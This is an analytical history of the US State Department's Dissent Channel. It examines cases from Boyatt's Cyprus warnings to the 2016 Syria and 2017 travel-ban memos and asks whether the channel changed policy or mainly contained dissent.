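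### Fewer messages, for better or worse

Bird found only five messages in 1983 and three in 1984 by the time he published. He asked senior officials why. Alfred Atherton, who ran the personnel system, thought the decline might represent "the success of the system", because officials already heard differing views while preparing policy papers. John Reinertson, who had just finished a term as chair of the Open Forum, said "fear is fairly pervasive". Michael Armacost, the under secretary for political affairs, didn't know whether to blame orthodoxy or fear of the consequences.

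Some evidence supported Atherton. When Boyatt became an ambassador, he let his staff send cables he disagreed with and added a paragraph giving his own view. Another officer told Bird that after a superior blocked a cable, the officer resubmitted it as a memo for the ambassador, who liked it and sent it to Washington under his own name. Decades later, a diplomat with 40 years of service wrote in Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel* that they had never used the channel but had sometimes changed policy by other bureaucratic methods.

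These routes depended heavily on the ambassador. Phil Kaplan, a senior member of the Policy Planning Staff, told Bird that an embassy should send only one assessment and that a good officer could work out a position with superiors. The policy papers Atherton had in mind were mostly written in Washington, and a veteran desk officer there admitted not reading embassy cables when busy. Many officers told Bird they were afraid to use the channel. Others thought it was useless, and one called it "a crock".

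A low count could therefore mean that staff had little need for the channel, were afraid to use it, or thought it was useless. Changes in the rules also make the counts harder to compare. An official who monitored the channel told the Journal that several of the 11 messages in 2001 did not meet the 1998 criteria.

### Road signs, a budget rule and a Secretary who wavered

Bird described more than 20 messages, very few of which produced the change the author wanted. In one that did, an officer in Panama argued that the Pan American Highway was so dangerous for American travellers that it needed warning signs, and the signs went up.

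An officer in Geneva objected to an order from Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary in charge of UN policy, that American delegations oppose all new spending by any UN body. The officer pointed out that the delegations would have to vote against a study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, which the Reagan administration would probably have welcomed, and suggested letting each delegation decide. Newell objected strongly. Elliott Abrams, another assistant secretary, supported the officer, and the dispute twice went up to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for political affairs. They kept Newell's rule but allowed the US ambassador to the UN, Jeane Kirkpatrick, to make exceptions.

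Both officers made specific requests that would take little to carry out. The Geneva officer could also show that the rule worked against the administration's aims, and had a powerful ally in Abrams. Even so, the officer won only part of the request, because the power to make exceptions went to Kirkpatrick instead of the delegations.

A message on a much larger question came close to succeeding under Carter. Vietnam had driven the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, but the ousted regime still claimed the country's UN seat, and the United States planned to vote in favor of that claim. Junior officers at the US mission to the UN wrote a dissent. Donald McHenry, a senior diplomat there, disagreed with them but helped them redraft it because he thought their argument deserved a serious debate. The message persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to change his mind. The department's East Asia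 bureau then persuaded him to return to the original plan, arguing that unseating the Khmer Rouge would alienate friendly governments in Southeast Asia and reward Vietnamese aggression.

Bird's account of Vance's change of mind relies partly on an unnamed officer who agreed with the bureau. If the account is accurate, this is the period's best example of the channel working as the department had promised, because the Secretary read the argument, took it seriously and heard the other side before deciding. The message would count as a failure if the channel were judged only by whether policy changed.

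### Boyatt on Cyprus

Thomas Boyatt, the best-known dissenter of the 1970s, got no such hearing. In early 1974, as the department's director of Cypriot affairs, he became convinced that Greece's military government was planning to overthrow Archbishop Makarios, the president of Cyprus. He predicted that Turkey would respond by invading the island and setting up a Turkish Cypriot state, and he wanted Washington to press the Greeks as hard as possible to stop. Boyatt described these warnings in *On Dissent in Foreign Policy* (2023), a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Greek officers overthrew Makarios on 15 July 1974, and Turkey then invaded and took the northern third of the island.

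Boyatt had sent his predictions through ordinary cables. He dated his dissent memorandum 9 August, more than three weeks after the coup, and called it a critique of how the department had handled the crisis. He argued that Washington should have warned the head of the Greek junta directly and, after the coup, pressed Greece to remove the new Cypriot leader before Turkey acted. He also argued that partition would not settle the conflict, according to Gurman's account in The Foreign Service Journal. That question was still open in August, but the memorandum came too late to prevent the disaster he had predicted.

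Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, removed Boyatt from his post almost immediately. The State Department's reply to the memorandum is dated 9 December, four months later. Bird describes the reply as a mere acknowledgement.

In 1975 a House committee led by Otis Pike subpoenaed the memorandum. Kissinger refused to hand it over, arguing that diplomats would not give candid advice if Congress could expose them to the kind of attacks they had suffered under McCarthy. He offered a summary, and then an "amalgamation" that would mix Boyatt's paragraphs with other people's and omit all names. Pike replied that by this standard, the department could comply by submitting a dictionary. The committee nevertheless accepted the amalgamation by eight votes to five.

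Boyatt did not want this protection. He wrote in 2023 that he, like every other Foreign Service officer, knew any retribution would come from the State Department. Kissinger's argument about candour was serious, but in this case confidentiality mainly protected the official who had ignored the warnings.

Boyatt's career recovered, largely because colleagues helped him. He credits the head of the personnel system with finding him a year of study, and Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior aide to Kissinger, with helping arrange his next post as deputy head of the embassy in Chile. He later served as ambassador to Upper Volta and Colombia. Almost 30 years after the crisis, Kissinger told an audience of retired diplomats that Boyatt had written "a prescient memorandum that did not receive the attention it deserved".

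### Purcell, Harris and their ambassadors

Purcell had less support. In July 1976 he told the embassy in Canberra that Australia's new conservative government was handling labour relations badly and that communists did not control the unions. His colleagues received this coldly, partly because of wider American worries about the Australian left and about a listening post at Pine Gap. The following January he submitted his annual labour report. Ambassador James Hargrove held it for more than a month, then forwarded it, calling it "tendentious" in an accompanying note. The embassy also wrote a competing report, a step Bird calls unheard of.

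Purcell began sending his reporting through the Dissent Channel. That spring he received the lowest performance rating of his career. A new ambassador, Philip Alston, arrived and asked Washington to transfer him. By Purcell's account, Alston told him he had little chance of winning a fight against an ambassador. Purcell retired at the end of 1977 but pursued his complaint.

The Foreign Service Grievance Board ruled in November 1978 that Purcell's use of the channel was "entirely appropriate" and that the embassy had penalised him for it. The board criticised his "angular" personality but ordered the department to remove the poor ratings from his file. An expert witness concluded that Purcell had judged correctly in all three cases the embassy cited as faulty judgment. The board refused only his request for letters of reprimand for those responsible, explaining that neither ambassador was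 a career officer and so neither had a personnel file to put a letter in.

The ruling is the clearest finding of reprisal from the channel's first decade. It vindicated Purcell almost a year after he had left the Service and imposed no penalty on either ambassador.

F. Allen "Tex" Harris (H. Allen in Bird's account) had similar trouble in Argentina. In 1977, the embassy in Buenos Aires assigned him to report on human rights under the military government. He documented about 9,500 cases of missing people, according to the Buenos Aires Times, while colleagues who wanted good relations with the military objected. His reporting so annoyed Ambassador Raúl Castro that Harris turned to the Dissent Channel. He received very poor ratings, and by 1984 the department had not promoted him.

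Harris also came across a file on the Yacyretá dam, for which the US Export-Import Bank was preparing to finance work by an American company, Allis-Chalmers. ADST's *An Unpopular Opinion* (2020) recounts that he noticed the Argentine manufacturer involved had close ties to the regime and that nobody had told Washington. A newspaper profile in the National Security Archive's collection says the loan would have benefited a company owned by the Argentine navy, which was torturing and killing prisoners. The bank cancelled the loan in July 1978. CADAL's *Human Rights and Economic Policy Under the Argentine Military Dictatorship* says the Carter administration then made restoring it conditional on human rights improvements, including a visit by inter-American inspectors.

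This is a far bigger result than road signs, and Harris's information probably contributed to it. But Bird does not connect Harris's dissent messages with the loan, and the Carter administration was already looking for ways to pressure the junta. Harris supplied a fact that officials lacked and could use at once, whereas Boyatt was asking Kissinger to admit a mistake.

Hargrove, Alston and Castro were all political appointees, whose careers did not depend on their standing in the Foreign Service. Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador in Dublin, was another. In 1994 four of her diplomats used the channel to oppose a US visa for Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, and the department's inspector general later found that she had retaliated against two of them. A ban on reprisal is hard to enforce against political appointees because they never come before a promotion board.

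AFSA gave Harris an award for dissent in 1984, and the department eventually gave him its highest honour. Boyatt notes that most winners of AFSA's dissent awards reached the senior ranks, and that a disproportionate number became ambassadors. But award winners are a poor sample of dissenters, since the judges choose officers whose colleagues already admire them. The comparison would leave out Purcell, who lost his career even though he won his case.

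### What the declassified messages look like

In 2018 the department released dozens of early messages and replies. One of the best constructed, dated 2 June 1978, is about Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In it, a political counsellor argued that President Mobutu Sese Seko's government was too corrupt to reform, citing his failure to carry out the changes he had promised the previous July. The counsellor warned that the danger of an anti-American revolution would grow the longer Mobutu stayed in power, and recommended that the United States work with Belgium and France to remove him. If they refused, the counsellor wrote, the United States should reduce its presence so that it could deal with his successors. The counsellor also named the offices that should receive copies.

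A busy Secretary could learn from one paragraph what was wrong, how the author knew, what to do, and what to do if that failed. Berndt and Holzer recommend much the same approach, advising dissenters to anticipate counterarguments, find allies and explain how the proposal serves the institution's mission. Boyatt adds that dissenters should state their experience with the country, and should leave dissent to others if they have neither expertise nor responsibility there. But a well-made message can still contain a risky proposal. Here the author asked Washington to help overthrow a head of state, Mobutu, who remained in power until 1997.

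*Normalization of Relations with Vietnam*, a March 1977 memorandum in the National Security Archive, was more modest. The USAID official who wrote it wanted better relations with America's recent enemy and identified specific sections of the aid laws that Congress should repeal. Anthony Lake, the director of Policy Planning, acknowledged the memorandum within nine days and named the person who would coordinate a reply. In that courteous and detailed reply, Lake wrote that the United States had stopped opposing international loans to Vietnam, and that the official's suggestions and the expected direction of policy were "now essentially in harmony".

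Lake attributed the change to the arrival of the Carter administration, which had taken office in January. A researcher who only counted how often policy later moved in a dissenter's direction would wrongly credit this message.

Other replies defended existing policy. In July 1972 someone at the embassy in Honduras protested against American inaction while Burundi's government was killing Hutus. The State Department replied that Washington was doing "the maximum within its limited capabilities". The director of the Policy Planning office signed the reply, but the drafting note shows that the Africa bureau, which was responsible for the policy, helped write it and that the bureau's head approved it.

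Copies of dissent messages sometimes reached the embassy concerned. In October 1979 Paul Kreisberg told a critic of policy towards Chile that the American ambassador there was among the recipients (*Your Dissent Channel Memorandum of October 1 1979*).

The fullest record of what happened after a dissent concerns the department's history books. In 1980 officials decided to re-examine volumes of diplomatic documents that they had already cleared for publication. David Trask, the department's chief historian, had argued against this for weeks and lost. On 11 June he appealed through the Dissent Channel, writing that the decision compromised the department's commitment to open government. He asked Policy Planning to keep the message from the offices he was criticising. Policy Planning sent those offices copies anyway, according to the Office of the Historian's *No Policy Issue Can Be of Comparable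 Importance*.

Trask then sent the official coordinating the reply many more memoranda, and in one called a concern of his opponents "just plain stupid". In early October the under secretary for political affairs held a meeting at which Trask debated two of his opponents. The under secretary endorsed Trask's way of weighing secrecy against openness and agreed that some NATO planning papers could be released after consultation with the White House, but mostly sided with the other officials on what to withhold. In his formal reply, Lake rejected the appeal completely and repeated the optimistic timetable that Trask had disputed. Officials had promised to print nine volumes by December 1980. None came out that year, and parts of the last did not appear until 1989.

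Trask got a serious hearing and was right about the delays, but he lost his appeal. Most of what historians know about it comes from memoranda and meeting notes, which show the arguments officials accepted and give a much fuller picture than the formal reply alone.

### Bosnia and the limits of credit

In early 1993 Secretary of State Warren Christopher hoped to end the war in Bosnia through negotiation, backed by sanctions but not force. That April, the State Department's Balkan specialists told him in a letter that this had failed. *U.S. Balkan Experts Urge Use of Force in Bosnia* (1993), a New York Times story printed in the Roanoke Times, reported that the letter called for military action against the Serbs.

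AFSA's *When Is It Ethical to Resign in Protest?* describes the letter as a joint Dissent Channel message from 12 officers. One of the signers, interviewed by The Foreign Service Journal (2013), remembered 13 people and "a classified letter" sent directly to Christopher. The signer said that superiors had for years refused to pass on the concerns of nearly all the mid-level staff working on the region. A paper in the Congressional Record (1994) also lists pressure from officers working on Bosnia separately from pressure by others who used the Dissent Channel. The letter may therefore have gone outside the formal channel, although it served the same purpose.

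Christopher met the signers. In the Los Angeles Times article *State Dept. Aides Urge Use of Military Force in Bosnia*, a senior official said Christopher thought it healthy for people with strong feelings to express them. The signers were embarrassed to see the letter in the press, which obtained it after Christopher had shared it with other agencies.

The immediate result of the Bosnia dissents was the opposite of what the signers wanted. As Ivo Daalder describes it in *The Problem from Hell*, the administration shelved bombing, tried to keep the war from spreading and accepted that Bosnia was in practice divided. NATO did not begin its sustained bombing campaign until August 1995, the month after Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. Some accounts credit the dissents with helping to bring about the Dayton agreement, which ended the war late that year, but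 the massacre probably did far more to change minds than a letter written two years earlier. In 1993, Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the UN, was reportedly urging air strikes too.

The letter deserves credit for identifying early what was wrong with the policy. It may also have helped officials who already favoured force. Nothing in the sequence of events shows that it brought the Dayton agreement closer.

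Several officers gave up on persuasion and resigned. George Kenney, who worked on Yugoslavia, left in 1992. Marshall Harris followed in the summer of 1993, after concluding that Washington was using the threat of air strikes to push the Bosnian government into accepting partition. In his oral history, Harris called this "the last straw". The Congressional Record paper reports four such resignations. Senior officers generally treated them as honourable, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *State Dept. Dissenters Dismayed Over Bosnia*. The newspaper's *Disagreement Over Bosnia* pointed out that open opposition also hurt the department by strengthening White House officials who thought career diplomats could not be trusted.

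### Three resignations over Iraq

The Journal's yearly counts show just one dissent message on any subject in 2002, as the Bush administration prepared for war with Iraq, and seven in 2003. Three diplomats resigned publicly in spring 2003, compared with the hundreds who left during the Vietnam War. They were Ann Wright, who had tried the Dissent Channel first, John Brady Kiesling and John Brown.

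In *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, Kopp attributes the quiet partly to the mood of the country. There was nothing like the unrest of the Vietnam years, and no senior official resigned on principle as George Ball had. He adds that dissenters had no accepted set of facts to argue from, because the administration trusted unreliable reports about Iraqi weapons over those of UN inspectors. Between 2003 and 2012, about 40 percent of the Service served at least 90 days in Iraq or Afghanistan, all as volunteers, although many had misgivings.

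A diplomat who resigned explained in the July–August 2013 issue of The Foreign Service Journal that leaving seemed a more effective way to publicise dissent than using the channel. The channel had confidentiality rules, so an officer who wanted to warn the public before the invasion had to leave or break them.

### Containment or slow influence

In a scholarly article that Seth Offenbach reviewed in 2011, Gurman argues that the channel has done more to "isolate, discipline, and contain dissent" than to advance dissenters' views. Officers who can register an objection are less likely to take it to the press, while the department can advertise its openness. In *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, published in The Nation, she adds that few messages directly affected the policies they criticised. She also acknowledges that remarkably few dissenters lost their jobs and that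 many won promotion, and she thinks the channel produced a kind of truce.

Several episodes fit this account. In 1975 Samuel Peale, a diplomat in the United Arab Emirates, was furious that Washington planned to restore full relations with Sudan, where gunmen had killed a former colleague. He drafted an ordinary cable objecting, but his ambassador thought it unsuitable for regular channels and told him to use the Dissent Channel. Policy did not change, and the ambassador called the reply "mealy-mouthed". The channel had taken Peale's argument out of normal discussion, where more people might have had to deal with it.

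Reinertson's experience as chair of the Open Forum also supports Gurman. In 1983, a dissent about economic sanctions arrived from Poland. Reinertson thought the department's draft answer was inadequate and wrote directly to the Secretary. Policy Planning staff complained that he had not cleared his memo with them, although he was supposed to monitor their work. A group of Forum members, known as the Sages, then drew up 17 proposals to strengthen the chair's position. The Sages complained that the Secretary never saw dissent messages and that many colleagues regarded the channel as a tool for "letting the system vent bottled-up pressures". When the Forum met to discuss the proposals in June 1984, Secretary George Shultz arrived late and gave a short speech about preventing leaks.

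Offenbach finds Gurman convincing on how presidents used the channel, but he notes that she focuses on Nixon and Ford and cites nothing from Nixon's presidential archives. Those limits matter for the claim that the channel was meant to contain dissent. The Secretary let junior officers change his mind about Cambodia, if only briefly, which he would not have done if he had wanted only to contain them. The channel also did a poor job of containing dissent over Bosnia, which ended in newspaper stories and resignations.

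Berndt and Holzer give the department's best reply, which is that messages have prompted policy reviews, shifted timetables, brought new people into discussions and led to meetings with the Secretary. A message that changed nothing at the time could still influence how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Boyatt, despite how he was treated, agrees that the channel has made senior officers more tolerant of disagreement.

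This is believable, and Berndt and Holzer have seen files that outsiders have not. But apart from the Blood telegram, which they say won support inside the department and helped create the channel, they identify no message that had these effects. Secrecy explains why they cannot describe recent cases, but not why they give no other examples from the 1970s, since many messages from that decade are now public. Influence that appears years later is also nearly impossible to disprove unless someone can trace it.

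The evidence up to 2003 supports Gurman's view that the channel produced few direct results. In his interviews, Bird found two, a set of road signs and a budget exception, and Kopp concluded that only a handful of messages had ever affected policy. Gurman's larger claim, that the channel mainly contains dissent, needs evidence about what dissenters would have done without it.

A message could calm its author and also change an official's mind, so both accounts could be true of it. To tell the two effects apart, a historian could trace the recommendations in the older messages through later policy papers, as the Office of the Historian did with Trask's appeal. If Berndt and Holzer are right, some officials should have cited the dissent, borrowed its argument or ordered a review because of it. The historian would also need to compare similar policies that drew no dissent, since many policies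 change anyway when a new president arrives.

Researchers could test Gurman's theory by looking at what dissenters did next. If the channel keeps dissent inside the department, officers who received a reply should have leaked or resigned less often than equally unhappy colleagues who never wrote. The comparison would be imperfect, because loyal officers may be more likely to use the channel. Promotion records for every dissenter, including those who never won an award, would show how much dissent usually hurt careers. The department plans to transfer its retired dissent files to the National Archives, but they are still classified, and much of this work would also require personnel records.

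## The 2016 Syria memo and the 2017 travel ban memo

Drafts of two later messages reached the press almost at once, so historians can study them without waiting for the archives. In June 2016, 51 State Department officials urged Barack Obama's administration to use limited military strikes against the Syrian government. In January 2017, about 1,000 employees objected to President Donald Trump's order barring travellers from seven Muslim-majority countries. Gurman wrote in The Nation that these were the two largest dissent messages in the department's history.

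### The case for limited strikes

By June 2016 Syria's civil war had lasted five years, and a ceasefire the United States and Russia arranged in February was collapsing. President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept bombing opposition towns and blocking aid convoys, and the Russian air force was fighting on his side. American aircraft were attacking the Islamic State, the jihadist group that controlled part of the country, but Obama did not want to attack Assad.

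In the leaked draft, the officials argued that Assad broke the ceasefire because he faced no consequences for doing so. As long as he had the military advantage and nobody deterred him, he would refuse the compromises that almost every opposition faction wanted. They proposed "targeted military strikes" in response to the worst violations, using aircraft and stand-off weapons, such as cruise missiles, which forces can launch from beyond the reach of air defences. They argued that this would give Assad a reason to observe the ceasefire, so aid would get through and the two sides could begin serious talks about a transitional government. The officials wanted Secretary of State John Kerry to lead those talks with full White House backing, as he had led the recent negotiations on Iran's nuclear programme.

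The 2016 Syria memo gave moral and strategic reasons for acting against Assad. The war had killed more than 400,000 people and driven 12 million of Syria's 23 million people from their homes. Washington needed Syria's Sunni Arabs to help defeat the Islamic State, but most Sunnis regarded Assad, who was bombing and starving them, as the main enemy. Washington could not expect Kurdish fighters to hold territory deep in non-Kurdish areas. The officials who signed the memo also thought that grounding Assad's aircraft would reduce the flow of refugees into neighbouring countries and Europe.

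CNN reported that the officials were urging regime change. Robert Ford, a former ambassador to Syria who had resigned over Obama's policy, denied this in *U.S. Diplomats Are Right on Syria* (Ford, 2016), pointing out that the officials left Assad's future for Syrians to negotiate. The draft supports Ford, since the proposed strikes would punish ceasefire violations and stop if the violations stopped. But the officials also wanted a transitional body with "full executive powers", which would have left Assad with very little power.

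The officials conceded that military action was "not a panacea", that Assad might withstand the strikes, and that relations with Russia could get significantly worse. They denied advocating "a slippery slope that ends in a military confrontation with Russia". Their main response to these risks was that the existing policy would have dire consequences too. This is a good reason to look for an alternative, but it doesn't show that strikes would be better. They did not explain what the United States should do if Assad kept bombing after the first strikes.

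### The leak and half an hour with Kerry

A small group drafted the Syria memo in secret before telling their superiors, according to a Reuters story in The Himalayan Times, *Obama, despite dissent on Syria, not shifting toward strikes on Assad* (2016). A person familiar with the matter said the group hoped to "spark internal discourse" and did not mean to publish the memo. CNN's sources said the group had discussed a memo for some time and went ahead when talks with Russia had nearly collapsed.

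The 51 signers were mostly mid-level officials who had worked on Syria during the previous five years. They ranged from a desk officer in Washington to a former deputy to the ambassador in Damascus, according to Landler (2016) in *51 U.S. Diplomats Urge Strikes against Assad in Syria*. No senior officials signed, although several shared the signers' concerns and Kerry had pressed Obama for stronger action. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2016) argued that senior officials, perhaps including Kerry, must have approved the memo. Kerry's views make that possible, but it conflicts with Reuters' account of how the group worked.

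A State Department official gave a draft of the memo to the New York Times, which published its story on 16 June, just after the department's leaders received the memo. The Wall Street Journal also reported the story. David Sanger, also of the Times, thought the speed of the leak showed that the leaker intended to tell Obama that his own diplomats could not support his policy. Reuters suggested that the leaker might have been thinking of a Clinton presidency, since Hillary Clinton was running for president and had favoured a tougher line as Secretary of State. Under either explanation, the leaker could have been someone who did not sign the memo.

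Kerry called the memo "an important statement" and said he respected the process. His spokesman, John Kirby, promised there would be no reprisals. On 21 June Kerry invited some of the signers to his outer office, a room few of them had ever entered. Sanger put the number at eight, and RFE/RL's *Kerry Thanks Dissenting Diplomats For 'Good Discussion' On Syria* put it at about ten.

Kerry talked with his visitors for half an hour. He asked what the legal basis for bombing Assad's forces would be without a UN or NATO resolution, and what would happen if American and Russian forces clashed by accident. He also asked about American pilots being shot down and the effect on the campaign against the Islamic State. He was careful not to agree with his visitors or reveal that he had made similar arguments to the president. That morning, Vice President Joe Biden had been blunter, saying on television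 that none of the recommendations explained "how to do what they're talking about".

Sanger found it remarkable that some of the people who ran day-to-day Syria diplomacy had never heard the reasons for the administration's caution. If they hadn't, the meeting gave them an explanation their superiors should have provided years earlier. That explanation is the clearest benefit anyone has traced to the memo.

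### The objections

Lawyers who had served under Obama also disagreed about Kerry's legal question. In Just Security's *Would airstrikes against Assad be lawful and effective?*, Ashley Deeks and Marty Lederman criticised the diplomats for saying nothing about legality. The UN Charter prohibits force against another state without Security Council approval or a claim of self-defence, and Russia could veto approval. Under American law, the president might also need authorisation from Congress, which had not granted it when Obama asked in 2013. Deeks and Lederman acknowledged that the diplomats had not proposed bypassing Congress.

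The draft contains something close to a legal argument. The officials quoted a 17 May declaration by the International Syria Support Group, the countries sponsoring the peace talks, under which a party that persistently broke the ceasefire could lose the protection it gave. But this depended on the judgement of the group's chairs, the United States and Russia, and Russia was unlikely to condemn its ally.

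Harold Koh, a former chief lawyer of the State Department, defended the signers in Just Security's *Another Legal View of the Dissent Channel Cable on Syria*. He questioned whether getting a legal opinion was up to them, asking "Since when was that their job", and argued that humanitarian intervention could be lawful. He added that the administration had apparently taken this position in 2013, when it considered striking Assad for using chemical weapons.

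The journalist Charlie Savage, in *The Obama Legal Team and the Lawfulness of Attacking Assad*, gave a more mixed account of that position. In a secret 17-page memo in late 2012, government lawyers had been fairly confident that a president could order limited strikes without Congress, but had found only weak arguments under international law. Much of their reasoning depended on the strikes being a response to chemical weapons, whereas the diplomats wanted to punish ceasefire violations, which would have been harder to justify. Goldsmith (2016), in *The Obama Administration's Views on the Legality of Intervention in Syria*, thought Koh had described the administration's views more accurately than Deeks and Lederman had, but doubted whether those views were correct.

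Koh was right about procedure, since dissent messages need no clearance. But the Secretary first asked about the law, and a paragraph on the legal question would have made the memo more persuasive, even if the answer was uncertain.

The strategic objections were at least as serious. Defense One (2016) reported that Obama's press secretary, Josh Earnest, asked how the United States could attack Assad's forces without harming civilians and said it "seems like a slippery slope". The Nation's *The Diplomats' Revolt on Syria* complained that the signers offered no endgame. In The American Conservative's *The Case for Attacking Syria Is As Flimsy As Ever*, a critic of both the memo and a similar later proposal thought it senseless to attack both sides in a civil war. Supporters of the later proposal replied that the strikes would only follow violations of a truce Russia claimed to support, and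 that Washington could warn Moscow in advance.

Ford answered with the example of Richard Holbrooke, the American negotiator in Bosnia, who had used NATO's 1995 bombing to change the Serbs' calculations before the Dayton talks. The precedent is relevant, but the Bosnian Serbs did not have Russian aircraft defending them, as the Syrian government did in 2016.

The main disagreement was about what Assad and Russia would do after the first strikes. The diplomats expected them to back down, so that the operation could stay as limited as the diplomats wanted. Obama feared that they would not, and that Washington would then have to escalate or reveal that its threat was empty. The diplomats were the ones asking for a change, yet they gave little evidence that Assad and Russia would back down.

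### Why Obama did not change course

Obama worried about leading the country into another war in the Muslim world after failing to get its forces out of Afghanistan and keep them out of Iraq. *50 U.S. diplomats dissent of Obama's Syria policy in internal memo* (Klapper, 2016) reports that military commanders were also reluctant, because they saw no clear alternative to Assad who could unify Syria. The Russian intervention had made strikes more dangerous than they would have been in 2013. Some of Kerry's diplomats believed that the United States could have stopped the barrel bombing earlier in the war by cratering Assad's runways.

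The White House was unlikely to change its policy in response to the memo. Obama had seven months left in office, and the day after the leak a spokeswoman said that he knew of the memo but hadn't read it. A senior official told Reuters that the proposals would get high-level consideration only if they fit "our contention that there is no military solution". This is a strange test for dissent, because it screens out anyone who rejects the policy's main premise. But the diplomats accepted that premise, writing that strikes would show Assad and his backers that "there will not be a military solution to the conflict". They disagreed with Obama about whether force could help convince Assad of this.

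### What later events can show

Less than a year later, on 6 April 2017, Trump ordered missile strikes on Assad's forces after a chemical attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun (discussed in Koh's *Humanitarian Intervention*). The strikes did not start a war with Russia, so an American attack on Assad did not have to lead to the confrontation Obama feared. But they also did not push Assad into the serious negotiations the diplomats would have hoped for.

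Neither result tests the memo's proposal well. The diplomats wanted a standing threat, tied to a ceasefire and backed by a major diplomatic effort. Trump ordered a single round of strikes in response to a chemical attack, and by then Assad had recaptured all of Aleppo and was in a stronger position.

The diplomats also predicted that the existing policy would lead to further disaster. The war went on for years, which supports their diagnosis but doesn't show that strikes would have saved lives, because a wider war might have killed more people.

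Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 through a military offensive, without a negotiated settlement. That counts against the belief, shared by Obama and the diplomats, that the war had no military solution. But by then Russia was heavily committed in Ukraine and much else had changed, so his fall is poor evidence of how he would have responded to American missiles in 2016.

It is fairer to judge the memo on what its drafters could have known at the time. They explained well why Assad had no incentive to keep the ceasefire, but they were much less convincing about their remedy. A specialist could have predicted most of Kerry's questions and tried to answer them in advance.

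### A thousand signatures in four days

Trump signed the travel ban on Friday, 27 January 2017. It stopped most citizens of Iran, Iraq, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen from entering the United States for 90 days, suspended refugee admissions for 120 days and blocked Syrian refugees indefinitely.

Over the weekend, a draft dissent message spread between embassies, going from Washington to Jakarta and then across Africa, according to a New York Times story printed by the Anchorage Daily News (2017). Diplomats forwarded it to friends, who added some passages and cut others, and a version appeared on Facebook. People signed by sending emails such as "I'm in", but some who wanted to sign could not find out who was collecting the names.

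In the draft, the State Department employees argued that the ban would not make Americans safer, because people who had recently arrived on visas had committed very few terrorist attacks in the United States, and some of the attackers came from countries the order did not cover, such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They also argued that the ban would offend governments that helped fight terrorism, and would stop people from bringing a sick child for treatment or attending a parent's funeral. They proposed instead continuous checks on all visa holders, whatever their nationality, and wider use of a programme that places Homeland Security staff in consulates.

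In The Washington Diplomat's *State Department Memo on Trump's Refugee Ban Long on Rhetoric* (2017), former diplomat Peter Van Buren called the memo long on emotion and short on concrete policy. He fairly noted that its economic figures were mostly global. The $250 billion in the draft, for example, was the amount that all foreign visitors spent in the United States in a year. He was less fair about the memo's alternatives, which were specific enough for officials to consider. The draft also shows signs of haste, twice referring to six countries after listing seven in the first paragraph.

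Van Buren also observed that the signers never claimed the order was illegal. A federal court soon suspended it, but the signers had argued only that it was bad policy.

On the morning of Monday, 30 January, Wittes, Hennessey and Jurecic published the draft with the names removed, before anyone had filed it (*Full Text of Draft Dissent Channel Memo*, 2017). That afternoon a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, about it. Spicer acknowledged that the channel was the department's way of letting career officers express themselves, then said that "they should either get with the program or they can go" (CNN, *Live Coverage of the White House Press Briefing*, 2017).

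The signers delivered the memo the next day to Thomas Shannon, the acting Secretary of State. The Associated Press's *Diplomats defy White House warning, criticize travel ban* reported that more than 800 people had said they would sign. *900 State Department Officials Are Reportedly Protesting Against Trump's Travel Ban* (Toh, 2017) put the number at about 900, and officials told the New York Times that it was around 1,000. If the highest figure is right, roughly one in 19 of the department's Foreign Service officers and civil servants signed.

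Spicer returned to the subject that day, after Trump had dismissed the acting attorney general, Sally Yates, for refusing to defend the order. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Sean Spicer* (2017), he distinguished between "sharing ideas" and "executing lawful orders", and said that every American had a right to an opinion. The signers had done nothing wrong by that standard. Diplomats told the Times that they would carry out the ban while trying to change it. But when a reporter asked whether his language would have a chilling effect, Spicer said no and returned to Yates, without withdrawing his remark about the diplomats.

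By contrast, the State Department's spokesman said that the new Secretary, Rex Tillerson, "endorses and defends" the channel, and added that using it meant respecting its confidentiality. The Washington Diplomat's *Trump's Refugee Ban Sparks Uproar at State Department* (2017) included that statement along with the doubts of several former ambassadors who disliked the ban. One of them, Edward Gnehm, questioned the point of filing a memo before Tillerson had started work.

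Trump issued a narrower order on 6 March. It removed Iraq from the list, exempted people who already had visas or permanent residence, and ended the indefinite bar on Syrian refugees. It also set out criteria for individual waivers. The administration was rewriting an order that a court had suspended, and it dropped Iraq on the Pentagon's advice, so the waiver criteria may not have been a response to the signers' complaint that case-by-case exceptions would not work. The Congressional Research Service concluded in April that neither this memo nor the one on Syria appeared to have shifted policy. No substantive reply to the signers seems to have become public. In 2025, Trump imposed restrictions on 19 countries.

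### Do mass signatures turn advice into politics?

| | Syria memo, June 2016 | Travel ban memo, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 51, mostly mid-level officials who had worked on Syria | About 1,000, from across the department |
| Drafting | A small group, in secret | Many hands, by forwarded email |
| Leak | An official gave a draft to the press around the time of filing | Lawfare published a draft the day before filing |
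| Official response | Kerry met some of the signers; Biden dismissed their proposals | Spicer told objectors to accept the policy or leave; the department defended the channel |
| Effect on policy | None apparent | None apparent; courts and the Pentagon better explain the later changes |

Kopp believes that dissent messages "change their character when signed by a crowd and publicized". In his view, the two memos became political statements that people valued for their number of signatures and used as ammunition. He also thinks a memo with 1,000 signatures, "or even 50", is sure to leak.

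A simple calculation supports his claim about the larger number. If each person who sees a memo has a 1 percent chance of giving it to a reporter, independently of the others, a leak is practically certain with 1,000 readers and about 40 percent likely with 50. The danger in 2017 was greater still, because the draft also reached people who decided not to sign, and nobody controlled the copies.

The Syria leak had a different cause. The drafters kept their group small at first, and then an official chose to give the text to a newspaper. One determined person could do the same with a memo that has only three signatures. Kopp also writes that both memos leaked before delivery, but the department's leaders already had the Syria memo when the Times reported on it. Two cases are a small sample. They are also a biased one, because outsiders would not know about a message that 40 people signed if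 it never leaked.

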